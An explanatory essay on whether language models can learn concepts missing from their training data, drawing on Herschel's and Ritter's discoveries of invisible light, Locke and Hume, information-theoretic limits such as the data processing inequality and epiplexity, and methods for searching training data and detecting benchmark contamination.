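# Whether AI models can learn concepts absent from their training data, and what tools add

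## The question, and the example of infrared light

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text will continue. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so people often conclude that they cannot know anything that writing left out. The usual reply is that humans cannot see infrared light, yet discovered it with instruments. Philosophers argued over a version of this question long before computers existed, when they asked whether a mind can have an idea of something it has never experienced. The question matters in practice for AI models because people now want them to help make scientific discoveries, which by definition are not in earlier texts.

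### How a language model learns

A model's parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it outputs for a given input. To train it, engineers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. An automatic procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) cites an estimate of 13 trillion tokens for the largest models of early 2024. A person reading 150 words a minute without a break would need over 164,000 years to read that much. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the parameters shift to make high-scoring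 attempts more likely.

Training data here means everything used to fit the model's parameters in any of these stages, including the model's own graded attempts as well as the original text. The training distribution is broader. It is the range of cases that the data came from, and how often each kind occurs. If a model is trained on newspapers, a sentence about a tax bill is inside the distribution even if that exact sentence was not in the data, because similar sentences were. A proof in a notation invented after the data was collected is outside the distribution.

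A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but its context still varies. The context is the text available to the model when it answers, including the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. A tool call is output in an agreed format that the surrounding software treats as a request to run an outside program, such as a calculator. The software runs the program and adds the result to the context. A fact can therefore reach a model through its parameters or its context, so one that was missing from the training data can still reach it through the context.

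A concept is a distinction or quantity that a system can use to predict, explain or act in new cases, whether or not the system has a word for it. By this standard, a model lacks the concept of infrared if it can recite the definition but cannot work out whether an infrared remote control works in a dark room.

Evidence about what a model can do usually comes from repeated attempts, since the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

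$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, while a model with a 0% success rate never will. Repeated attempts can therefore make a rare ability dependable, if someone can run enough of them and recognise the right answer. A rare ability is hard to tell from an absent one by results alone. A hundred failures in a row are weaker evidence of an absent concept than they look, because the 1% model fails all 100 attempts 37% of the time, and even a 3% model does so about once in twenty.

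### The strong claim and the first replies

The strongest form of the claim is that a model cannot learn what is not in its data. Felin and Holweg, who write about management and decision making, defend something close to it. They regard a language model as a machine that turns one way of saying something into another, and they do not think such a machine can produce new knowledge, except by random fluke.

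Felin and Holweg's main illustration is a thought experiment about a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. The overwhelming majority of those texts would place the Earth at the centre of the cosmos, including Aristotle's works, Ptolemy's careful calculations and the popular textbooks that summarised them. The training data might also include Copernicus, but thousands of years of opposing texts would far outnumber his work. The model would describe Galileo as deluded because, on Felin and Holweg's account, a language model's only measure of truth is how often a claim appears. They add that it could not distinguish Galileo's unpopular view from the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer who was wrong about astrology, and would probably rate the astrology higher.

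This is an odd example for the claim, because the 1633 library already contains the idea of a Sun-centred system, which Copernicus had published ninety years earlier. The thought experiment is about which of two recorded views a model would endorse, and is little help in judging whether it could form a view that nobody had recorded. Nor does a view's overall frequency alone determine what a model predicts, since a model continuing a letter by a follower of Copernicus must predict Copernican sentences, however rare they are in the library. The library would also contain evidence, such as Galileo's report that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's, whose full range Ptolemy's arrangement cannot produce. Whether a model could use that evidence against the majority view would need to be tested. Felin and Holweg's remark that a model with only text cannot run an experiment to find out who is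 right still holds. They also say in a note that they are describing past and current AI, and that future systems might replicate the kind of reasoning they credit to humans.

In *Language models*, Vishal Misra (2025), a professor at Columbia University, picks a later date. He argues that a model given the physics written before 1915 and unlimited computing power would never derive relativity. He says it could refine Newton's approximations and connect existing results, but could not reject absolute time and propose spacetime, because that takes a new conceptual structure. In support, he mentions measurements of transformers, the type of network behind language models, which in controlled settings came within 0.1 bits of the ideal calculation for updating probabilities on evidence. He takes this precision to mark a boundary between sophisticated interpolation and real discovery. The result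 is suggestive, but it describes how well a network weighs evidence in controlled settings. Misra would need a further argument to show that a large model could never get beyond the possibilities it was trained on.

The date is also wrong for the purpose. A physics library that stops just before 1915 already includes Einstein's 1905 rejection of absolute time and Hermann Minkowski's 1908 proposal of spacetime. It lacks general relativity, the theory of gravity as curved spacetime that Einstein completed in November 1915. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a similar argument using general relativity. Zahavy argues that generative AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction (inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts). General relativity suits this argument because Einstein had so little observational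 data to find patterns in.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the other side using the example of a medical report. The report describes a patient who has become confused and shaky, then gives the ammonia level in the patient's blood. The doctor who wrote the report only had to copy down the measurement, but a model in training has to predict it. Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal". Training then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes "normal" more likely. Over a great many reports, this rewards the model for learning how illness works, because knowledge of medical phrasing alone is not enough to predict the lab result.

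The argument seriously weakens the view of a model as a word-frequency table. It is less relevant to absent concepts, because the link between ammonia and confusion is in the reports, spread over thousands of them, and the model extracts it. The site's example of learning that goes beyond human records is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It studied only games against itself and surpassed the best human players within three days. Those games are also training data, so it did not learn from nothing. It generated its own examples, and the rules of Go determined who had won. If Anyone Builds It concedes that the real world is far more complicated than Go, and that none of this shows that language models in particular will learn to automate science.

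The blogger Andy Masley distinguishes new knowledge from radically new concepts. He says new knowledge is easy to produce. For example, he asked Claude to estimate how many restaurant avocado toasts would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington, and it answered roughly half a billion, with sources. Presumably nobody had held that belief before, it is justified, and it seems to be true, but two web searches and some arithmetic would have produced the same answer. On radically new concepts, he agrees with the sceptics. He finds it hard to imagine a present-day model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had ever implied that they exist.

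That last condition is very strict. Records of debts more or less imply negative numbers, and so does any subtraction problem that a clerk declared impossible. A reader commented under Masley's post that people developed negative numbers piece by piece over a long time. If those people had hints, a fair test cannot require a model to do without them.

### Herschel's thermometers

Infrared light is a good case to examine because its discoverer published his readings. William Herschel, the astronomer who had discovered Uranus in 1781, wanted to observe the Sun through a large telescope without hurting his eyes, so he tried coloured glasses as filters. Two red glasses dimmed the light enough but let through more heat than his eye could bear. Green glasses let through more light but less heat. He began to suspect that some colours of sunlight heat things more than others.

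Herschel described the test in *Investigation of the Powers of the Prismatic Colours*, read to the Royal Society in March 1800. He fixed a prism in a window so that it threw the Sun's spectrum onto a table, and let one colour at a time through a slot in a sheet of pasteboard onto a thermometer with a blackened bulb. Two more thermometers in the shade nearby showed any change in the temperature of the room. In about ten minutes, red light raised the exposed thermometer by 6⅞ degrees Fahrenheit (the mean of two trials), green by 3¼ and violet by 2. He also looked at small objects under a microscope in each colour, and judged the light brightest between yellow and green. The brightest colour was evidently not the hottest, and the heat was still increasing where the visible colours ended. Herschel guessed that the heat peaked slightly past the red, and that radiant heat might consist partly of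 what he called, with some embarrassment, "invisible light".

Herschel signed a second paper, *Experiments on the Refrangibility of the Invisible Rays of the Sun*, nine days after the first. He covered a small stand with white paper, ruled lines on it half an inch apart, and let only the last fringe of the red fall on its edge. He placed one thermometer beyond the end of the visible light and two controls on the same line, 2½ and 4 inches off to the side. In the first trial, the exposed thermometer rose from 45 to 50¼ degrees while the nearer control fell from 45 to 43¾, a difference of 6½ degrees by Herschel's count.

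| Place of the thermometer | Rise, allowing for the control | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ½ inch beyond the red | 6½° | 10 minutes |
| 1 inch beyond the red | 5¼° | 13 minutes |
| 1½ inches beyond the red | 3⅛° | 10 minutes |
| 1 inch beyond the violet | none | 12 minutes |

He also swapped thermometers, in case the first had some quirk. The replacement's reading rose too, but only by 2¾ degrees, which he attributed to its much smaller bulb losing heat faster. Later that day he looked for the point of greatest heating and measured rises of 7 degrees in the full red, 8 at the edge where the red faded out, and 9 just outside the visible light.

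Warm air or scattered heat might still have explained all this. In May, Herschel's *Experiments on the Solar, and on the Terrestrial Rays that Occasion Heat* reported a better test. He placed a flat mirror where only the invisible rays could strike it and tilted it towards a thermometer nearly four feet away. That thermometer rose 4 degrees in ten minutes, while a second one, within an inch of it but outside the reflected beam, did not change. When he removed the mirror and left everything else in place, the first thermometer fell 4 degrees, so drifting warmth could not explain the rise.

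The physicist John Leslie nevertheless accused Herschel of sloppy observation and said his own instrument had shown nothing beyond the red. According to American Scientist's *Herschel and the Puzzle of Infrared* (2012), independent experiments by the Royal Society later proved Leslie wrong.

Herschel was much less steady about what he had found. In the second paper he leaned towards a single cause for light and radiant heat, on the principle that one should not admit two causes where one will do. By November he had changed his mind. Herschel, in *Experiments on the Solar, and on the Terrestrial Rays that Occasion Heat*, the second part of the May paper, drew a curve of brightness and a curve of heat over the same spectrum. Where the light was strongest there was little heat, and where the heat was strongest there was no light at all. Coloured glass seemed to separate the two even within the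 visible red: a dark red glass plainly let red light through, yet it stopped 692 of every 1,000 heat rays that fell in the same place. If those had been the same rays, he reasoned, the glass would have treated them alike. (For the heat he had a measurement. For the light he relied on observations he had not yet published, and on how things look through red glass.)

The readings were accurate, but the conclusion drawn from them was wrong. American Scientist explains that the two curves show quantities that do not belong on one graph, because the brightness curve depends on the sensitivity of the human eye. *Early Infrared Astronomy* (Lequeux, 2009) adds that a glass prism crowds long wavelengths together, so a thermometer bulb catches a wider band of wavelengths in the infrared than in the yellow. The heat therefore appears to peak beyond the red, although sunlight is strongest in the yellow.

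### Ritter's silver chloride, and the forty years after

Herschel had found nothing beyond the violet. Johann Wilhelm Ritter, working in Jena, expected to find something there because he belonged to a German philosophical movement that saw opposite poles everywhere in nature. If heating rays lay past one end of the spectrum, he reasoned, their opposite should lie past the other. No physicist would now accept this reasoning. Skulls in the Stars' *The discovery of ultraviolet light* (2024) recounts that he first looked for cooling rays and found none. On 22 February 1801, he tried silver chloride, a salt that blackens in sunlight. According to the University of Jena's magazine Lichtgedanken, he projected the spectrum onto paper coated with the salt in a darkened room, and the paper turned especially dark just past the violet, where he could see no light. He announced his discovery of what is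 now called ultraviolet light in a few lines of a letter.

The means to detect invisible rays had been available for a generation. *The Discovery of the Invisible Rays of the Solar Spectrum* names Landriani and Rochon, who measured heat in different parts of the spectrum in the 1770s, and Carl Scheele, who published on silver chloride and light in 1777. None of them looked past the ends of the visible colours, because they had no reason to take measurements where there was apparently nothing to measure.

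Physicists took until the 1840s to settle that heat rays, light and Ritter's "chemical rays" are one kind of thing. One line of evidence was polarization, a property of light that makes a ray behave differently depending on the orientation of the glass or crystal it meets. If radiant heat were light, it should show this too. In 1830 Baden Powell of Oxford found no trace of polarization in heat from dark sources, but Whewell's history of science says the question remained doubtful with the thermometers of the day. Macedonio Melloni and Leopoldo Nobili then built a far more sensitive electrical detector. James Forbes detected the polarization of heat, and Melloni confirmed it. In 1835 André-Marie Ampère proposed that radiant heat and light are both waves, and that the invisible ones are just longer. Lequeux reports that Melloni, the leading expert, still disagreed two years later and accepted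 the idea only in 1842. Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault showed in 1847 that near-infrared rays interfere and diffract as light does. In the 1860s a physics course in Paris still called the identity of heat and light "probable".

These people detected rays they could not see in three steps. First, they used a device that responds to the rays, through mercury that expands or silver chloride that blackens. Second, the device made the response visible, as a column of mercury against a scale or a dark patch on white paper. Third, they inferred the cause, using the thermometers in the shade, the swapped bulbs and the mirror to rule out others. Each step can fail separately. Landriani and Rochon had the device but put it in the wrong places, while Herschel took good readings but drew the wrong conclusion about the nature of the rays. In 1800 he had a usable concept of rays that bend less than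 red light, heat things and reflect from mirrors, but he did not have the concept of infrared light as a longer wave. Anyone who asks whether a learner has acquired "the concept of infrared" has to say which of these two concepts they mean.

### Ideas without experience

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), held that all the mind's materials come from experience, either of the world or of the mind's own workings. The mind can repeat, compare and combine these simple ideas without limit, but it cannot make a new one. He invited readers to try imagining a taste they had never experienced. David Hume held much the same view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), but offered a counterexample. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one, and sees all the others arranged from darkest to lightest. He will notice a gap where the missing shade belongs. Hume thought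 the man could fill it from his imagination, but considered the case too peculiar to justify changing the rule.

Herschel's discovery is consistent with Locke's view, because he combined ideas he already had, of rays, bending, warmth and invisibility, into a compound idea that fitted his readings. He gained no new simple idea, and nobody since has found out what infrared looks like. Masley takes a very similar position on language models, with "radically new concepts" in place of simple ideas. That position shares an old difficulty with Locke's, which is that it is often unclear which concepts are simple. Negative numbers, for example, can seem radically new, but they can be built from the idea of debt.

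Hume's missing shade of blue also differs from infrared in having neighbours on both sides. The man works out what lies between them, whereas infrared lies past the end of the visible series. The trend in Herschel's readings suggested that something was there, but he could not tell from the trend alone how far it extended. At the violet end, the same kind of reasoning with the same thermometers would have led him to believe that nothing was there.

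The usual infrared example is also slightly unfair, because humans do sense infrared as warmth on the skin, and Herschel's first clue was a hot feeling in his eye. Ultraviolet is a better example, since Ritter had no sensation of it to start from. People blind from birth, who learn about colour from what others say, are even closer to a language model's situation.

The history of infrared light shows that a learner can reason its way to a concept of something it cannot sense, but it does not show that a language model can. Most people who know about infrared learned of it by reading or from someone else, as a model does, rather than by putting a thermometer past the red end of the spectrum. The comparison is informative only for a learner in Herschel's position, with no text on the subject to consult. Herschel could move the thermometer half an inch, wait ten minutes and get a number that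 was in no book. A model trained on a fixed body of text cannot take a new measurement, and information theory implies that no computation on the text can recover a measurement that left no trace in it. A model connected to an instrument could get the number, but it would still have to decide where to put the thermometer, keep another in the shade for comparison, and go on doubting an explanation that already seemed to fit.

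## Deciding what kind of information is missing

Herschel needed thermometers because no book contained his readings. Much other information that no text states can be obtained without measurement, so the first step in judging whether a model could learn a concept is to work out what kind of information its training data lack. The data may imply the information without stating it. Known facts and rules may determine it, although nobody has done the calculation. Or the data may not determine it at all, in which case only observation can supply it.

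### Implied, uncalculated and unobserved

Suppose a hotel's guests complain in their reviews about bells at six in the morning, a view of gravestones, and wedding parties blocking the car park. Nobody writes that the hotel is next to a church, but the reviews together imply it. Scientific papers can do the same. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. He found no paper that connected these findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment. Together, the papers implied that the idea was worth trying, but it took a trial to find out whether fish oil helps patients.

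Information that has not yet been calculated requires a different kind of work. The price labels in a shop determine the cost of a basket of groceries before anyone adds it up. Likewise, the motions of the Earth and Moon, together with the law of gravitation, determined the dates of this century's eclipses long before astronomers calculated them.

Reading and arithmetic can't reveal how much milk is left in a neighbour's fridge. Until 2012, the mass of the Higgs boson was unobserved in the same sense. Physicists had predicted the particle in 1964, and theory and earlier experiments had narrowed its mass to a range, but physicists at CERN had to produce the particle to learn that it is about 133 times as heavy as a proton.

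One way to sort a doubtful case is to imagine two worlds with identical training data. If the answer could differ between them, the data do not determine it. The neighbour's fridge could be full in one world and empty in the other, but the cost of the groceries would be the same in both if the data include the price labels. The hotel example is slightly less certain, because the guests could have heard recorded bells beside a pet cemetery. This test does not separate implied information from uncalculated information, because the data more or less determine both. To find what is implied, as in the hotel example, someone has to notice a connection between remarks that nobody had put together, while the grocery total only requires someone to complete a known procedure.

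### A limit on what computation can add

Information theory gives an exact limit on what a model can know about a fact that its data do not fix. Call the fact *W* and the data *D*. The entropy *H*(*W*) is the uncertainty about *W* before anyone looks at the data, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. *H*(*W*|*D*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information, which is the amount that the data reveal about the fact:

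$$I(W;D)=H(W)-H(W\mid D).$$

Now let *f*(*D*) be anything that someone computes from *D* alone. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

$$I(W;f(D))\le I(W;D).$$

Processing data cannot add to the information they contain about a fact. Anyone who has *D* can compute *f*(*D*), so *f*(*D*) contains no evidence about *W* that was not already in *D*, and it may contain less. The theorem also covers random steps, as long as the randomness is unrelated to *W*. A trained model's answer is one such *f*(*D*). A larger network or a longer training run changes *f* but not *D*.

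Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and leaves no record of the result. The training data then has zero mutual information with the result, so a model of any size has a 50% chance of guessing it correctly. Repeated attempts can hide this. A model that guesses at random ten times has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once, so its pass@10 looks almost perfect even though it has no information about the result. The ten guesses also give no way to tell which of them are right.

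A sensor changes the situation. If it reports the correct side 90% of the time, for heads and tails alike, one reading supplies

$$1+0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.53\ \text{bits},$$

and a model that trusts it is right 90% of the time. No cleverer treatment of that one reading can do better. Now add a second sensor whose errors are independent of the first one's. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, the answer is right with probability 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%. When they disagree, which happens on 18% of tosses, the model is back to guessing.

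With two readings, accuracy averaged over all tosses is still 90%. The second reading helps because the pair supplies 0.74 bits of information about each toss, and disagreement between the readings shows which answers to doubt. With a third sensor, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. These gains require the sensors' errors to be independent. Copying the first reading a thousand times, or having a model generate a thousand synthetic readings from it, produces perfect agreement but adds no information.

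The condition that *f* uses *D* alone is easy to break without noticing. The blogger Nottingham, who disclaims any training in the field, argues that information often enters through the choice of *f*. One of Nottingham's examples is a published argument that subtracting the true average of a random quantity from each observation gives more useful results than the observations themselves. But only someone who already knew the true average could subtract it. The same problem applies to language models. If a person who saw the coin land decides which of two models to keep, the result of the toss has entered the data, even though no document contains it. *D* has to include whatever people knew when they chose the examples, wrote the scoring rules or picked the best of many attempts.

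### What the limit leaves open

The inequality limits what anyone can learn from data about the world, but not how they can describe the data they already have. For example, a table of heights and weights determines each person's weight divided by the square of their height, now called the body mass index. Such tables existed before the statistician Adolphe Quetelet proposed the ratio in the nineteenth century. The ratio added no information about the people in them, but it gave him a way to compare people of different heights, and he could also try it on people he had never measured. Many new concepts can likewise be defined without new data, although the data limit how well they can predict something else, such as blood pressure.

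The data can also grow after training. Whatever enters a model's context becomes part of *D* for that answer. If *C* is the new material, then

$$I(W;D,C)=I(W;D)+I(W;C\mid D),$$

where the last term is what *C* reveals about the fact beyond what the training data already did. A thermometer reading can make that term large, and so can this morning's newspaper. A calculator cannot if its inputs come from *D* alone, because its output is then just another *f*(*D*) and the term is zero. Yet calculators are obviously useful, and explaining why takes a measure of information that depends on how much computing the user can do.

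### Calculation as a source of usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set of prediction methods an observer can use, and measure how much better the best of those methods predicts with the data than without it. If the set contains only methods for reading ordinary language, the encrypted messages provide almost no usable information and the decrypted ones provide much more. Decryption therefore creates usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality.

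Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, use the same measure but reject that description, writing that processing makes existing information easier to use but creates none. They are right about the theorem, but it concerns mutual information, and Xu and colleagues measure something else. Nottingham objects that, in the encryption example, an observer would need outside knowledge of the language to recognise the decrypted text among the gibberish. This objection is weaker, because the observer in the version Xu and colleagues analyse has the public key, and with unlimited computing power anyone can work out the private key from it without further facts.

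Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take the idea further by separating what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. They consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\left\{|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

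The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program. The length of the winning program is the data's "epiplexity", a measure of the structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract. Noise has almost no epiplexity because no program helps to predict it. A simple repeating pattern also has almost none, because a very short program is enough to predict it. In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run. The more a network's prediction error falls, and the longer it keeps falling, the more structure the network has learned.

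Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test the claim that computation can create such structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own present state and those of its two neighbours. They filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language-model networks to predict the last row from the first. The first row and the rule completely determine the last row. With rule 15, which produces a simple periodic pattern, the network soon learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, whose results were effectively noise, it made no progress. With rule 54, it kept improving slowly and learned much more structure than with the other two. The three programs were almost the same length and ran for the same number of steps, but they produced very different amounts of learnable structure.

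Another of their experiments bears more directly on absent concepts. A program made a random table of how likely each of eight symbols is to follow each of the others, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. It then gave the network the symbols and only part of the table. To predict well, the network had to estimate the hidden part from the symbols it had seen so far. Its final error matched the theoretical optimum for a predictor that does this, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything. The model that had to predict the ammonia level in a doctor's report was in a similar position. Finzi and colleagues also give the example of predicting the murderer's name in a mystery novel. A network can therefore learn a procedure that wasn't used to produce its training data, if that procedure helps it predict the data.

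The information that computation creates in this sense depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, gives the example of a simulator that produces artificial market crises. A risk model that is given only the simulated prices has a lot of structure to discover. If it is also given the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which is about AI in fundamental physics, says that a deterministic calculation adds no information in the absolute sense but can make explicit structure that a limited observer could not reach before. Zhang and colleagues could probably accept that wording.

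A model can learn a lot of structure and still do poorly on new cases, as Finzi and colleagues stress. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial datasets to show why. One had a rich, repetitive background and few clues to the question Li would later ask, while the other had a plainer background and many clues. Li's measure of learned structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three training runs, but in two of them the network trained on the second did better on altered test cases. The experiment is weak evidence against epiplexity itself, however, because Li's measure is essentially the lowest prediction error the network reached. Finzi and colleagues count that remaining error as a sign of randomness in the data, separate from the structure a network has learned.

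Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), whose team shares two members with Finzi's, call the link between epiplexity and performance on new cases "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a small model on each of five kinds of text and found that the kinds with higher epiplexity gave better average scores on seven tests (a correlation of 0.88, from only five points). They then used an estimate of epiplexity to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. That model averaged 43.3% on ten tests, a small gain over ordinary sampling (42.2%) and the best existing method (42.8%).

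The line between calculating and observing also blurs when a calculation would take too much computation. Observation may then be the only practical way to get the answer, even though the answer is already fixed. For example, all the theorems of mathematics follow from its rules, and kothasuhas (2025) points out in the blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* that a short program could list every theorem the proof-checking software Lean accepts by trying every possible string of characters. But the program would take too long to reach an interesting one. Similarly, a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape, but for decades the calculation was out of reach, so biologists measured shapes with X-rays instead.

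### Several rules for the same data

Even data that contain plenty of structure rarely single out one concept. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Most people continue it with 32, because each number is double the one before. But the same five numbers answer a question in geometry. Mark *n* points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line. The largest number of pieces into which the lines can cut the circle is

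$$1+\binom{n}{2}+\binom{n}{4},$$

which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, and then 31. The seventh terms are 64 and 57. There are infinitely many other candidates. Adding any multiple of (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) to the doubling rule leaves the first five terms alone and can make the sixth any number at all.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with more than one theory. A learner that still picks one must have some preference among the rules that fit, and that preference is its inductive bias. A common one is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The two-part description above is a version of it, since a longer rule is chosen only if it shortens the record of the data by more than the length it adds. Doubling and circle-cutting both reproduce the five numbers exactly, so the choice goes to the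 shorter rule, which is doubling in most notations.

However, what counts as short depends on the notation. For any data, the lengths of the shortest programs in two programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is negligible for a library of data, but for five numbers it can easily change which explanation is shortest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a preference for "green" has to come from something other than those emeralds.

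A neural network's inductive bias comes from its design, its training procedure and the amount of computing it can use. Finzi and colleagues saw the effect of computing power when they returned to rule 54. They compared a network that had to predict the final row in one step with one that could write out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the one-step network did better and absorbed more and more structure, which they attribute to its learning about "gliders", patterns that travel along the row and collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, with a much shorter description of the data. They think it had probably found the simple rule that produces the gliders, in which case the two networks had learned different things from the same data.

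The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of the same chess games, with either the moves or the final position given first. Both orders contain the same information by the standard measure. Working back from the final position to the moves is harder, and the networks trained that way absorbed more structure. After further training, they were also more accurate at judging which player was ahead, but no better than the others at chess puzzles.

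Correct predictions on familiar cases therefore don't show which concept a model has learned. A network that predicts the next positions of the planets may have learned Newton's law of gravitation, or a rule that matches it only on orbits like those in its training data. Telling the candidate rules apart requires a case where they disagree, such as the sixth number. How to get that number depends on what information is missing. If the training data mention that the numbers count pieces of a circle, the model only has to connect that fact to the sequence. If the prompt states the geometrical rule, the model only has to calculate. If the numbers are readings from an unknown machine, someone has to wait for the next reading.

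| What is missing | Remedy | Sign of the wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Something the data imply but do not state | Bring the scattered evidence together in the context, or train on more of it, and have the model reason across it | New measurements only repeat what a careful reader could have inferred from the existing documents |
| A result that known facts and rules fix but nobody has calculated | Allow more steps of reasoning, supply a computing tool, or train the model by practice | More documents make no difference and errors grow with the length of the calculation, while a short program gets the answer |
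| A fact that nothing in the data fixes | Make an observation, or obtain a record from someone who has | Larger models and more attempts give more confident or more consistent answers, but accuracy stays at the level of guessing |

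## Checking that a concept was absent from the training data

Researchers need to know that information was missing from the training data before they can choose a remedy. Nobody can read trillions of tokens to check, but there are four other ways to establish that a concept was absent. Researchers can search the data, train a new model only on text from before the concept existed, remove the topic before training, or test a model on something they have just invented.

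### Searching the data

Researchers can search training data only if they have access to it, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish theirs. Most searches therefore use the data of models such as OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases its full training data.

Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that avoids this by building a list, in advance, of every position in the collection, sorted by the text that begins there. All the places where "angular momentum" occurs are then next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last to count them. Building this index for 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one large computer and used 10 terabytes of disk. After that, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds.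 The team put four open collections on a public website, where anyone can search them at almost no cost.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index but starts from a model's answer. It finds the longest passages of the answer that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. A search through 3.2 billion documents takes about four and a half seconds. In one example, OLMo solved a problem from an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found that the fine-tuning data contained the line of its answer that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model had therefore been trained on that step, but the match does not show that it copied the step, and the team warns users not to treat matches as causes.

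Both tools depend on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how much this matters for computer code, where a programmer can rename variables without changing what a program does. Renaming breaks up the long matches that OLMoTrace relies on. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. It scored higher than the rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable.

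### What a failed search misses

Training data can contain a concept without its English name. If a search for "angular momentum" finds nothing, the data could still contain the German word *Drehimpuls*, a paragraph about a skater who pulls in her arms and spins faster, or a satellite simulation whose programmer called the quantity L. Infini-gram can look for documents that contain several phrases at once, such as "skater" and "spins faster", but someone has to think of each description first.

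Developers face the same difficulty when they try to delete test questions from training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after developers delete exact copies: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and text that other models generated. A model that learns from another model's answers can pick up material that its own developers never collected.

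Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common such leftovers are. They searched all the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 and a 1% sample of its earlier training text. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, and picked out the passages whose lists were closest to that of each test question. A language model then judged whether each passage set the same task as the question or supplied the insight needed to solve it.

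They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming-competition site. Standard cleaning methods, including several that AI companies have described for their own models, each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word in data that the Olmo team had tried to clean. The team has since corrected this.

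"Duplicate" is defined broadly here. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is an ordinary function that does so, of a kind nearly all working programmers have seen. The broad definition suits a claim that a concept was absent from the training data, because any passage that supplies the insight would make that claim false.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how much duplicates help. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88%, and it rose just as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates made little difference. The gains did not carry over to a separate test of detective stories. This is weak evidence that the model had learned something narrow, because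 Olmo 3 was barely better than guessing on that test to begin with. In other subjects, reworked logic puzzles barely helped and sometimes lowered scores, while reworked Python exercises also raised scores on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%.

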